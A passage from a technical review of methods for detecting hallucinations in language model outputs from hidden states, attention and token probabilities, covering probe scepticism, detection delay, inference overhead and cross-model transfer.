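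The **parametric knowledge score** measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's next-token prediction. Many researchers think these layers, found in each transformer block, store learned facts. Sun and colleagues convert the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and just after the layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if the layer changes nothing. Suppose a source gives Elna Marsk's birth year as 1934. Before the layer, "34" has a probability of 0.7 and "31" has 0.3. After the layer, "34" has 0.2 and "31" has 0.8. The divergence is 0.13, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the layer has made "31" more likely than the source's "34".

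The hallucination score combines the two:

score = α × (sum of parametric scores) − β × (sum of external scores),

where the sums cover selected layers and heads, and α and β are positive.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones, while late feed-forward layers had higher parametric scores on hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues disturbed the selected heads and amplified the selected layers. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. They concluded that the model more often attends to information and then loses it than fails to attend to it. A lookback ratio could easily miss such a loss.

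The parametric score is only a proxy for memory, since a feed-forward layer can also change a prediction based on grammar or style. ReDeEP scores individual tokens, but Sun and colleagues average those scores and evaluate whole responses. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that results at that level largely reflect the type of task. It is therefore unclear whether the highest-scoring tokens are the wrong ones.

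*CORTEX* measures the source's influence more directly. An open model processes the answer twice, once with the source and once without, and the detector takes the difference between the two sets of hidden states. This difference also includes influence that reaches a token through earlier parts of the answer. A classifier trained on these differences had a token AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 on RAGTruth's questions, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the two best methods that used only the pass with the source. *CORTEX* needs token labels and a second pass, so it loses much of the third view's efficiency, but its results support the premise that the source affects supported and unsupported words differently.

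### The same attention features with a sequence model

In 2026, Itkin tested lookback features on the RAGTruth responses from open models. The attention came from a proxy, a different model that read the source and the finished response. He gave the same features to a linear classifier that judges each token separately and to a recurrent network that reads the whole sequence in both directions.

| Proxy | Linear classifier, AUC | Sequence model, AUC |
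|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Much of the weakness was therefore in the classifier rather than the attention features. This makes sense because people label whole spans, so the word "of" inside a hallucinated phrase gets the phrase's label even though it may receive ordinary attention. Unlike a per-token classifier, a sequence model can infer that label from the neighbouring words. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning where annotators start and end their spans.

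The network is also nonlinear, which could explain part of the improvement. Itkin isolated the effect of word order only for his own 33 text-based features, where it accounted for 44% of the gain over a linear classifier. With those features, a network that read only from left to right scored 0.80, while one that read in both directions scored 0.84.

A streaming detector would probably gain less from changing the classifier. Frasca and colleagues used a graph network that passes information along attention links, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. This raised the token AUC from 0.72 to 0.75 on answers and from 0.74 to 0.75 on summaries. The data differ from Itkin's, but the small gains suggest that much of his sequence model's improvement comes from later words, which a streaming detector wouldn't have yet.

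Using a proxy also weakens the original explanation. Qwen3 14B didn't write the responses, so its attention can't show directly whether the generator neglected the source. A simpler explanation is that a model reading the response attends to a matching source passage when a word is supported, and has no such passage to attend to when the word is invented. In that case, the detector is comparing the response with the source, much as LettuceDetect does. Itkin's text features had an AUC of 0.82 on the same responses, and combining them with the lookback features gave 0.87, so attention still adds information that the text features lack.

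### When the answer comes from memory

A lookback ratio is of little use for detecting hallucinations when the prompt contains no source text. If the whole prompt is "Write a biography of Elna Marsk", the ratio compares attention on that request with attention on the biography so far. Neither contains an independent record of her birth year. If the model learned the year, it is stored in the weights, and an attention head can attend strongly to her name whether the year that follows is right or wrong. The method in *CORTEX* doesn't apply either, because there is no source to remove.

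However, more detailed attention patterns carry some information. Ferrando and colleagues had already found that certain attention heads give less weight to the name of an unknown entity. On film questions answered from memory, Frasca and colleagues reached a response-level AUC of 0.80 with attention alone, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe on hidden states. But on arithmetic problems, adding hidden states to their network raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.81.

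The token-level results are weaker. The monitor in *LEMON*, which also used token probabilities as an input, was trained on source-based tasks. It had an average AUC of 0.68 on answers that ten other models gave from memory, compared with 0.54 for token probability. Each model supplied at most 100 test answers. An AUC of 0.68 is too low to mark individual words reliably, so a hidden-state probe is the better choice for long answers written from memory if labelled data are available.

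## The sceptical view: detectors read confidence or familiarity, not truth

A language model stores what its training text made likely, whether or not it is true. Its hidden states might therefore look the same for a wrong birth year as for a correct one. Sceptics argue that detectors built on a generator's internals measure something that usually accompanies truth. This could be confidence (how strongly the model favours one answer) or familiarity (how much it has learned about the subject).

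A detector can separate true from false text only if the signals it reads differ between the two. If they differ mainly because the model retrieves nothing about a subject or is uncertain between answers, the detector can be expected to miss confident errors about familiar subjects and flag correct statements about obscure ones. This argument applies to detectors that read hidden states, token probabilities or attention, but not to a separate model that compares the text with a reliable source.

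### An early warning from negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested an existing truth-probe design. They gave LLaMA 30B short statements, roughly half of them true, about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained small neural networks to predict from a late hidden state whether each statement was true. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, which they had not seen in training.

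Then they negated the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

A probe that responds to how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together would score a sentence and its negation alike and get most negations wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) later identified three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and proposed a probe with more than two classes. But the negation result shows how a probe can be accurate on a new subject without detecting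 truth.

### Errors that draw on real knowledge

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the sceptical argument by having Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might wrongly answer "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. Asked about an unknown person, it might answer "Portland" without any such association.

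To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, because the model had relied heavily on the name. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

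They then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
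| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, uses no information from the model. Yet it scores 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors, not far below the best probe's 0.93. Much of what a probe detects in this group could therefore be familiarity.

On associated errors, token probability scores 0.49, no better than guessing, and the best probe reaches only 0.69 even though it was trained for this kind of error. However, the sorting rule biases the result towards the sceptical view, because it selects wrong answers that depend on the name even more than a typical correct answer does. The probe's higher score suggests that hidden states contain information besides confidence. That information could be a trace of the error itself, or the probe may have learned which kinds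 of question the model tends to get wrong.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It refused questions it had answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%.

Associated errors made up only 1% of answers about the least popular subjects, but 14% of answers about the most popular ones, where they were 29% of all errors. If newer models mainly fill gaps in their knowledge of obscure subjects, confident errors will probably become a larger share of the remaining errors.

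### Confident errors when the model can answer correctly

A model sometimes makes confident errors even though it has learned the right answer. To find such errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put extra text before each question, such as a childlike request for help with a school project, and kept the questions the model now got wrong.

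They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the runner-up, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the certain side of the threshold. Chat training seemed to make this worse. About a fifth of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model, and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

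For Llama on one trivia dataset, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so these errors are not just random.

In a follow-up, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorted errors by both knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
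| The model has not learned the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They counted an answer as learned if the model gave it in all six attempts, and as not learned if it never did. To check this division, they shifted the model's hidden states in the direction that separates correct answers from errors. The shift corrected 13% to 21% of errors when the model had learned the answer, but only 5% to 7% when it had not.

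Even with harmless prompts, models sometimes gave wrong answers despite having learned the right ones. Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Across models, datasets and prompt styles, such errors affected 4% to 14% of the questions whose answers the model had learned. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors.

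The most useful evidence in favour of probes comes from Simhi and colleagues, who trained linear probes on one prompt style and tested them on another. Performance fell by less than 5%, although any two styles shared only 29% to 47% of their errors. Since the model had learned the answer to every question in this test, the probes couldn't succeed merely by recognising unfamiliar subjects. In a separate comparison, they found that methods based on certainty did much worse on errors the model made with high certainty than on errors overall, whereas a linear probe did only slightly worse.

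This is good evidence against the claim that probes detect only familiarity or token confidence. But the prompt styles drew on the same pool of questions, so the test shows transfer to new wording rather than to new facts. It also leaves out the hardest case for a probe, in which the model learned a false answer and has no correct one that could conflict with it.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

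A detector trained on correctness labels may not learn to detect correctness. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten small open models to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They used a linear probe at the top of the network and LoRA adapters, much like the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics were not in the training data.

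They compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how strongly the model favours any one option:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

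Before training, the models' stated estimates correlated at 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.73 with accuracy, though part of this increase may come from using a probe instead of a stated number. Whether the probes tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, they correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

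This is probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions. After training on arithmetic, the models' predictions tracked their accuracy on arithmetic questions but their consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions tracked consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training data. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how well it performs on familiar kinds of question, but relies on how concentrated its own answers are for other kinds.

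A token-level probe has more information, because it reads hidden states while the model writes the answer. Even so, a probe fitted to an existing answer may track the model's commitment to that answer rather than its truth. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a truthfulness probe on a model's first answer, froze the probe and continued the conversation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept.

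### Does beating token uncertainty answer the objection?

Supporters of probes reply that supervised probes beat uncertainty scores on the same text. On LongFact, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues also found that their probes detected wrong answers in mathematics, where there is no obscure name to recognise.

The LongFact result shows that probes use more than token uncertainty, but this is consistent with the sceptical view. A probe could outperform entropy by separating the model's confidence in the fact from its uncertainty about wording, or by detecting familiarity, which entropy measures poorly.

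Supervision may also explain part of the gap. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a stronger baseline by training a classifier on the question, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among repeated answers, then measured how much hidden states improved it. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, AUC rose by 0.029 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. When the baseline also included the full response text, Llama's gain was 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052). Hidden states therefore added information, but much less than a comparison with raw entropy would suggest.

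On a second task, in which the models had to recall catalogue identifiers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, the gains were at most about 0.004. We can conclude little about hidden states in general from this result, because Qwen's detector already reached an AUC of 0.98 using the identifier's text alone.

A high overall score can also hide poor performance on confident errors. If *a* is the share of errors that are associated, a single detector's overall AUC is

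*a* × (AUC on associated errors) + (1 − *a*) × (AUC on other errors).

In Llama's answers to Cheang and colleagues' prompts, associated errors made up 16% of all errors (*a* = 0.16). Weighting the AUCs of 0.69 for associated errors and 0.93 for the rest by their shares gives 0.89 overall, almost the same as the LoRA probes' scores on LongFact. This is only an illustration, because the two AUCs come from separately trained probes. But even a detector that did no better than chance on associated errors could score 0.90 overall if its AUC on the rest was 0.98.

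An internal trace of the right answer would be better evidence for probes. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that in a substantial fraction of failures, the first token of the correct answer could be decoded from intermediate layers even though the model selected another token. This makes it less plausible that a confident error leaves no trace. However, they already knew the correct token, information a detector lacks. They also didn't separate confident failures from uncertain ones.

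The evidence so far contradicts the strongest sceptical claim, that probes detect only confidence and familiarity, but it supports the weaker claim that probes are much worse at catching errors the model makes through confident recall.

### An experiment that would decide it

Cheang and colleagues tested short completions and recommended reporting associated and unassociated errors separately. The same could be done for long answers:

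1. **Label by hand.** People check the entities in an open model's long answers. Web-search labels can count obscure truths as hallucinated, which would hide a probe's false alarms on them.
2. **Measure certainty.** The model rewrites each entity ten times from the text before it. Certainty is the share of attempts that give the same answer.
3. **Measure knowledge.** Direct questions show whether the model can give the correct fact in six out of six attempts, as in *HACK*.
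4. **Train two detectors on the same data.** One is an ordinary probe. The other uses only token uncertainty, agreement among the rewrites and the popularity of the subject.
5. **Compare like with like.** Researchers report AUC for each group of errors against correct entities of equal certainty, and the false positive rate for correct facts about obscure subjects.

Without the matching in the last step, a detector of confidence would score well by ranking uncertain errors above certain truths. If the sceptics are right, the probe's AUC among highly certain entities should be close to 0.5, and the probe should often flag obscure truths. If probes detect error itself, their AUC should stay well above 0.5 and above that of the second detector. With 300 errors and 300 correct entities in a group, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.5 would extend about 0.05 either way.

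The answer could well differ between the groups. *HACK* suggests that a probe would beat guessing when the model has learned the right answer, but there is no comparable evidence for facts the model has learned wrongly. If a probe trained on many such errors still detects them with an AUC close to 0.5, better probes are unlikely to help, and a system would have to check confident statements against an outside source.

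## How early an error can be detected, and at what cost

A streaming detector can keep an error from the reader only if its score rises at the token where the error begins or very soon after. AUC doesn't measure this delay, so a detector can rank tokens well overall and still flag an error a sentence late, after the reader has seen it.

### The first token stands out

In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh measured how the signal changes within a hallucinated span. They recomputed the next-token probabilities for RAGTruth responses from four open models, grouped the tokens of about 6,900 hallucinated spans by their position in the span, and compared each group with the correct tokens. Entropy distinguished the first token (the onset token) from correct tokens with an AUC close to 0.8 in every model. For later tokens, the AUC was only slightly above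 0.5.

The likely reason is that the model's uncertainty is concentrated at the start of the invented name. When it invents the "Holst Prize" for Elna Marsk, many names could follow "won the", so it spreads its probability widely. After "Hol", the next token is almost certainly "st", and "Prize" is then easy to predict, even though these tokens are part of the same invention.

The warning can also come before the error. Entropy depends on the probabilities from which the model picks a token, so a system can compute it before the model generates "Hol".

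An AUC of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy detects an invention. The correct tokens in the comparison include words such as "of" and the later parts of real names, which usually have low entropy. The first token of a real prize's name could also have high entropy if the model might have mentioned several prizes. Comparing the first tokens of false names with the first tokens of true ones would be fairer. Snel and Oh grouped correct tokens by their position in the response, which doesn't separate the first tokens of names from other tokens. They also found that the first-token AUC varied heavily between responses.

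The labelled span can also start before the error. In the ultrasound example, nothing in the span is wrong until "the best pictures" at its end. A detector that reads from left to right doesn't have those words when it reaches the start of the span, so some delay is unavoidable.

### Carrying the signal forward

If the onset token gives the strongest signal, a detector should retain that signal while scoring the next few words. The recurrent network that Itkin trained can do this because it passes a summary of the text from each word to the next. (Itkin treats each word as one token.) Hallucinated words in RAGTruth come in runs. After one hallucinated word, the chance that the next is also hallucinated is 0.902, so a run lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.902), or about 10 words, on average. Knowing the previous word's true label would remove 76% of the uncertainty about the next word's label. A detector doesn't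 have the true labels, but the network can estimate them.

The network takes 33 features per word as input. Twenty describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source. Seven come from an entailment model that compares each sentence with the source. The other six come from TinyLlama, a small language model, and mostly measure how surprising the word is. No feature that Itkin tested alone had an AUC above 0.641.

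| Classifier, with the same 33 features | Token AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear, one word at a time | 0.730 |
| Nonlinear, one word at a time | 0.765 |
| Recurrent, words in random order | 0.791 |
| Recurrent, left to right | 0.802 |
| Recurrent, right to left | 0.817 |
| Recurrent, both directions | 0.840 |

Only the left-to-right network could run during generation, and its result of 0.802 is barely above that of a network that reads the whole answer in random order. Reading from right to left works better, perhaps because many of the features already summarise the preceding words, so the following words add more information. The left-to-right network also reacts slowly. The average score it assigned was 0.42 just before a hallucinated span and only 0.57 fifteen words into it.

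Even this network can't run as designed while the model is still writing, because a word's entailment scores depend on its whole sentence and one feature is the word's position as a fraction of the final length. Without these inputs, a live version would probably score lower.

Hidden states are available immediately, but Itkin found them surprisingly weak on this task. A linear probe on four layers had a token AUC of 0.57 on Mistral 7B's responses and 0.54 on Llama 2 7B's. A recurrent network using the 33 features reached 0.83 and 0.77 on the same responses. The linear probe's low scores are hard to reconcile with the results of CH-Wang and colleagues, whose probes did far better than guessing on similar tasks. Overfitting is one possible explanation, since four layers give the probe more than 16,000 numbers per token. Adding the hidden states to the 33 features lowered the AUC, which is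 consistent with overfitting.

### How many words get through

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the delay itself, which is the number of words from the onset to the first alarm. He borrowed a method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up evidence word by word:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + ln(p₁/p₀)).

Here p₁ is the probability of the current word's features if the word is hallucinated, and p₀ is their probability if it is correct. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long correct passage can't make it so negative that it hides a later error. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4.6 and the first four hallucinated words contribute 2.0, 0.8, −0.3 and 2.4. The sum goes from 2.0 to 2.8, 2.5 and 4.9, so the alarm goes off on the fourth word, a delay of three words.

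A theorem from statistics limits how fast any detector can be. If it may raise one false alarm per 100 correct words on average, its delay is at least about ln 100 divided by the average evidence in each hallucinated word. Itkin estimates this evidence at 3.5, which gives a minimum of 4.6 ÷ 3.5, or 1.3 words. Actual detectors are much slower at the same false-alarm rate:

| Detector | Average delay when it catches the error | Errors caught |
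|---|---|---|
| Linear, one word at a time | 30.8 words | 31% |
| Nonlinear, one word at a time | 17.9 words | 40% |
| Recurrent, left to right | 13.4 words | 30% |
| Recurrent, left to right, with CUSUM | 11.5 words | 24% |

The median hallucinated span is 5 words long, so the false phrase is usually complete before an alarm comes 11 or 13 words after it starts. When Itkin counted each missed error as a delay lasting to the end of the response, the average delay was between 56 and 66 words.

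Hallucinations tend to persist from word to word, but memory helps detectors less than this would suggest. The fastest detector needs 19 fewer words than the slowest. A better score for each word saves 12.9 of these, and adding up the evidence across words saves 4.5. The recurrent network saves another 1.9, which is within the noise. The remaining gap to the minimum delay comes mostly from the score, which captures only 0.78 units of evidence per word instead of 3.5. Itkin added a feature based on five more samples from the generator, but the detector became no faster.

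One false alarm per 100 words is also a lenient limit. A RAGTruth response has about 120 words, so if false alarms came at random, 70% of fully correct responses would trigger at least one.

The share of errors caught should also be compared with chance, which Itkin doesn't do. Suppose an error starts halfway through a 120-word response and a system raises an alarm at random on 1% of words. Its first alarm would come after the onset in 25% of cases, about 27 words late on average. The linear detector is hardly better than this. The recurrent detectors are clearly faster than chance, but they don't catch many more errors. Early false alarms are probably part of the reason. When Itkin tightened the limit from one false alarm per 50 words to one per 200, the recurrent CUSUM detector caught 32% of errors instead of 19%, most likely because fewer alarms went off before the error.

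These delays may still be underestimates, because the detectors use the same 33 features, some of which depend on words the model has not yet written.

### SingProbe: token scores from whole-response labels

The probes in *SingProbe Technical Report* use only hidden states that exist when the model writes each token. Each probe reads three layers, one near the bottom of the network, one in the middle and one near the top. A small attention block combines them into separate scores for the user's intent, unsafe content and hallucination. The probes have 2 million to 12 million parameters, and the generators have 0.6 billion to 753 billion.

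Using several layers helps more with detecting hallucinations than with safety. The hallucination AUC was 0.775 with one layer, 0.796 with three and 0.799 with eight, while the safety scores hardly changed.

Since each training response has only one label, the loss gives high-scoring tokens more weight as training goes on. If the probe currently gives token t a score of p(t), the token's weight in the loss is

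weight(t) = exp(β × p(t)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(β × p(s)/T) over all tokens s in the response,

β = (standard deviation of the scores) ÷ τ, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

T and τ are fixed constants. The loss for a response is the sum of each token's weight times its binary cross-entropy. The table shows the weights for a four-token response, assuming T = 0.25.

| | Score 0.1 | Score 0.1 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.8 |
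|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

The factor β starts near 0 and rises as the scores spread out. Without it, a token that the untrained probe happened to score highly could dominate training from the start. The Sing Team sees this weakness in Constitutional Classifiers++, a similar method from Anthropic.

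This loss does not favor early detection. In a hallucinated response, a high score ten tokens after the error lowers the loss as much as a high score on the error itself.

The team's hallucination tests don't show how early an error can be detected either, because each one classifies a whole response by its highest token score. The table compares the AUC of the team's detector with that of the best other detector they tested, for two generators, Ling-3.0-tiny (8 billion parameters) and Ling-3.0-flash (124 billion). Of the other detectors, *DRIFT* (2026), which also reads hidden states, did best on average.

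| Whole-response test | SingProbe, tiny | Best other, tiny | SingProbe, flash | Best other, flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing responses, average of six datasets | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| RAGTruth alone | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| The generator's own answers, average of seven datasets | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.727 | 0.655 |

SingProbe's advantage is largest on the generator's own answers, the case that matters for live use. But its AUC for whole answers is a modest 0.727, ranging from 0.86 on questions about a supplied passage to 0.49 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

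Two of the six datasets, RAGTruth and FAVA, have span labels, so the team could have measured token-level AUC on the same responses. But it reports token-level results only for unsafe content, where the AUC averaged 0.948 for the larger generator. Its timing benchmark, SingStreamBench, also covers only unsafe content.

### The cost of scoring every token

SingProbe's strongest result is how little it slows generation. It runs inside vLLM and SGLang, a similar serving program. The Sing Team tested it on Ling-3.0-flash with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token responses. The probe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% with one request at a time and by 0.45% with 32 at once. Scoring the prompt as well increased the time to the first token by about 1% to 2%.

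*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a similar monitor for unsafe content with slightly higher overhead, adding between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total time on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fastest version scores each token separately, and the slower ones keep a running memory of the text. Much of the engineering went into moving the scores out of the serving software without making other requests wait, because that wait can add more time than the probe's own computation.

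*PGuard* can also save time by outputting a score once every few tokens. This is reasonable for unsafe content, which usually extends over a phrase or passage, but it would be riskier for hallucinations if the signal is concentrated in one onset token. The versions with a memory would be safer because they still process every token between scores.

Detectors that don't use hidden states need more time or computation. Reading attention maps added 6% to 8% to generation time in *LEMON*. Itkin's recurrent network is tiny, but its features require a 1.1-billion-parameter language model and a 350-million-parameter entailment model. The language model alone needs roughly 16% as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter generator, or 1.6% as much as one with 70 billion. The entailment model also must reread up to 400 words of the source for every sentence. The extra computation may be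 worthwhile for a closed generator, whose hidden states aren't available.

### Errors in long reasoning

In a long chain of reasoning, one error can affect everything after it. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes to detect, after each sentence, whether that sentence introduces an error and whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Claude 4.5 labelled about 200,000 sentences from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lu, Pan and colleagues represented each sentence by a weighted average of its tokens' hidden states, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as much as the first, so the probes can score a sentence only once it is complete.

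The AUC for detecting errors in single sentences was 0.88 on Llama, 0.87 on Qwen and 0.93 on a DeepSeek reasoning model. On Llama, the AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last third, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 rose from about one third to over 80%. Early in the reasoning, the probe evidently ranks sentences well but gives nearly all of them low scores, probably because errors are rarer at that stage. A lower threshold at the start would catch more early errors but also cause more false alarms.

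The score for the reasoning as a whole rises quickly after an error but falls slowly. In one example, the sentence score dropped soon after the model corrected itself, but the overall score took several more correct sentences to return to a low level. A system that relied on the overall score could interrupt a model that had already fixed its mistake.

Whether an alarm counts as late also depends on the labelling rule. Suppose a model gets a sum wrong and then correctly carries the wrong number through three more steps. Min and colleagues' rubric marks the original mistake, and marks a later step only if it adds an independent error. Lu and colleagues also use an overall label, which marks the reasoning as wrong for as long as it depends on the mistake. A detector that first fires on the third step would raise a false alarm under Min and colleagues' rubric but be correct under Lu and colleagues'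 overall label.

An early alarm may also reflect a hard question rather than an error. In a test on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the detector in *DRIFT* read only the first part of each answer. Its AUC after 5% of the answer was 0.049 lower than after the full answer. Much of its signal was therefore probably present before the model had written most of its mistakes. Such a score can help a user decide whether to trust an answer, but it can't show which step is wrong.

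### Delay on factual errors

Itkin's detection delays apply to text that departs from a supplied source. Only a few partial figures exist for statements that are false about the world.

The shortest delay comes from *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), whose detector combines hidden states from several layers. Its score crossed the alarm threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after the hallucination began, with a spread of 0.4. Token precision was 72% and recall was 68%. Because the detector failed to flag nearly a third of the hallucinated tokens and the spread is so small, the average almost certainly leaves out missed errors. The paper's example, "The capital of France is Zurich", should be much easier to detect than a wrong birth year for an obscure chemist.

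The Sing Team also built a medical version of its probe, with one signal trained to predict an error within the next 32 tokens. In responses with a harmful medical error, 55% of first alarms came by the point where the error could be confirmed. This is encouraging, but the figure treats an alarm two tokens before the error the same as one 200 tokens before it. The probe also missed many harmful responses. It flagged 52% of them with a threshold chosen to flag at most 10% of harmless responses, and 12% with a 1% limit.

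The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues could provide a better measurement of the delay. Under the span-max rule, the alarm for a caught entity comes no later than the entity's last token. The median span is 5 tokens, so the delay would usually be at most 4. However, Obeso and colleagues score each entity as a whole, so their tests don't show which token triggers the alarm.

None of these tests fully measures detection delay. A full measurement would use human labels for the first token that makes a statement false, such as the "31" in "1931", report the delay at a fixed rate of false alarms per answer, and count missed errors as well as detected ones.

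Another useful test would show whether a probe can warn of a false fact before the model writes it. The Sing Team did this for unsafe content by scoring harmless openings and sampling eight continuations of each. The continuations turned unsafe about 2% of the time after the lowest-scoring openings and 43% of the time after the highest-scoring ones. For facts, one could stop the model just before a name or date, record the probe's score, sample continuations, and check how many are false.

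The results should also separate uncertain errors from confident ones, because entropy misses the confident ones. None of these studies shows whether a hidden-state probe detects a confident factual error at its first token, several tokens later or not at all.

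## Whether a detector trained on one model works on another

Developers replace their models often, and labelling entities by web search is expensive, so a detector would be more useful if it could outlive the model it was built for. Suppose model A has a working detector and model B replaces it. The word "transfer" can then mean any of the following:

| What carries over from A to B | Setup for B | Extra work while B writes |
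|---|---|---|
| The whole detector, including model A, which reads B's text | None | A processes every token of B's text |
| A's answers and their labels | Train a new probe on B | Almost none |
| The weights of A's probe, converted for B | Run B on some unlabelled text | Almost none |

### Judging text by another model

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models, using that model's labelled answers. They then ran each detector on the answers of all five models. The AUC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score.

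They conclude that the probes mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on which model wrote the text. Part of the agreement could also come from the labelling, because Claude labelled all five sets of answers and the test prompts were the same for every model. A probe that had learned some of Claude's labelling habits would score higher on any model's text.

Detectors built on larger models did better on every generator's text, but every detector did worse on text from larger generators. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large generator states true facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned, so the detector can't recognise them as true. Label errors might also contribute, because if larger generators hallucinate less, Claude's false alarms make up a larger share of the "hallucinated" labels, which would lower even a perfect detector's measured AUC.

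Obeso and colleagues note that the advantage of larger detectors could partly come from having more trainable parameters, since identical LoRA settings give a larger model more of them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has 2.5 times as many layers as the 8-billion one, and they are twice as wide, so its adapters have about five times as many parameters. This is probably not the main reason for the advantage, because linear probes, which have no adapters, improved by a similar amount. Their AUC on LongFact was 0.013 higher on the larger Llama, compared with 0.011 for LoRA probes. But each probe was tested on its own model's answers, so these differences could come from the size of the generator as well as the size of the detector.

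A detector's size seems to matter less when it can compare the text with a source document. Itkin cites a RAGTruth detector that reads a separate model's activations. The detector's AUC varied by only 2.3 points across an eighteen-fold range of model sizes.

A probe adds almost no computation when it uses the generator's own hidden states, but using model A to check model B requires A to process the whole text too. If the 8-billion-parameter Llama checks the 70-billion one, this adds roughly 11% to the computation per token. The 70-billion model is the more accurate detector, but it needs about nine times as much computation as the 8-billion model it checks. In either case, the detector can check text as it is generated, because it reads from left to right. If the generator is closed, using another model is the only way to use hidden states.

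In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) also used the hidden states of smaller open models to check other models' outputs. They found that their probes generalised to models whose outputs were not in the probes' training data. Since these probes judge whole claims, the result doesn't show whether token-level scores carry over as well.

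### Text-only detectors and unfamiliar generators

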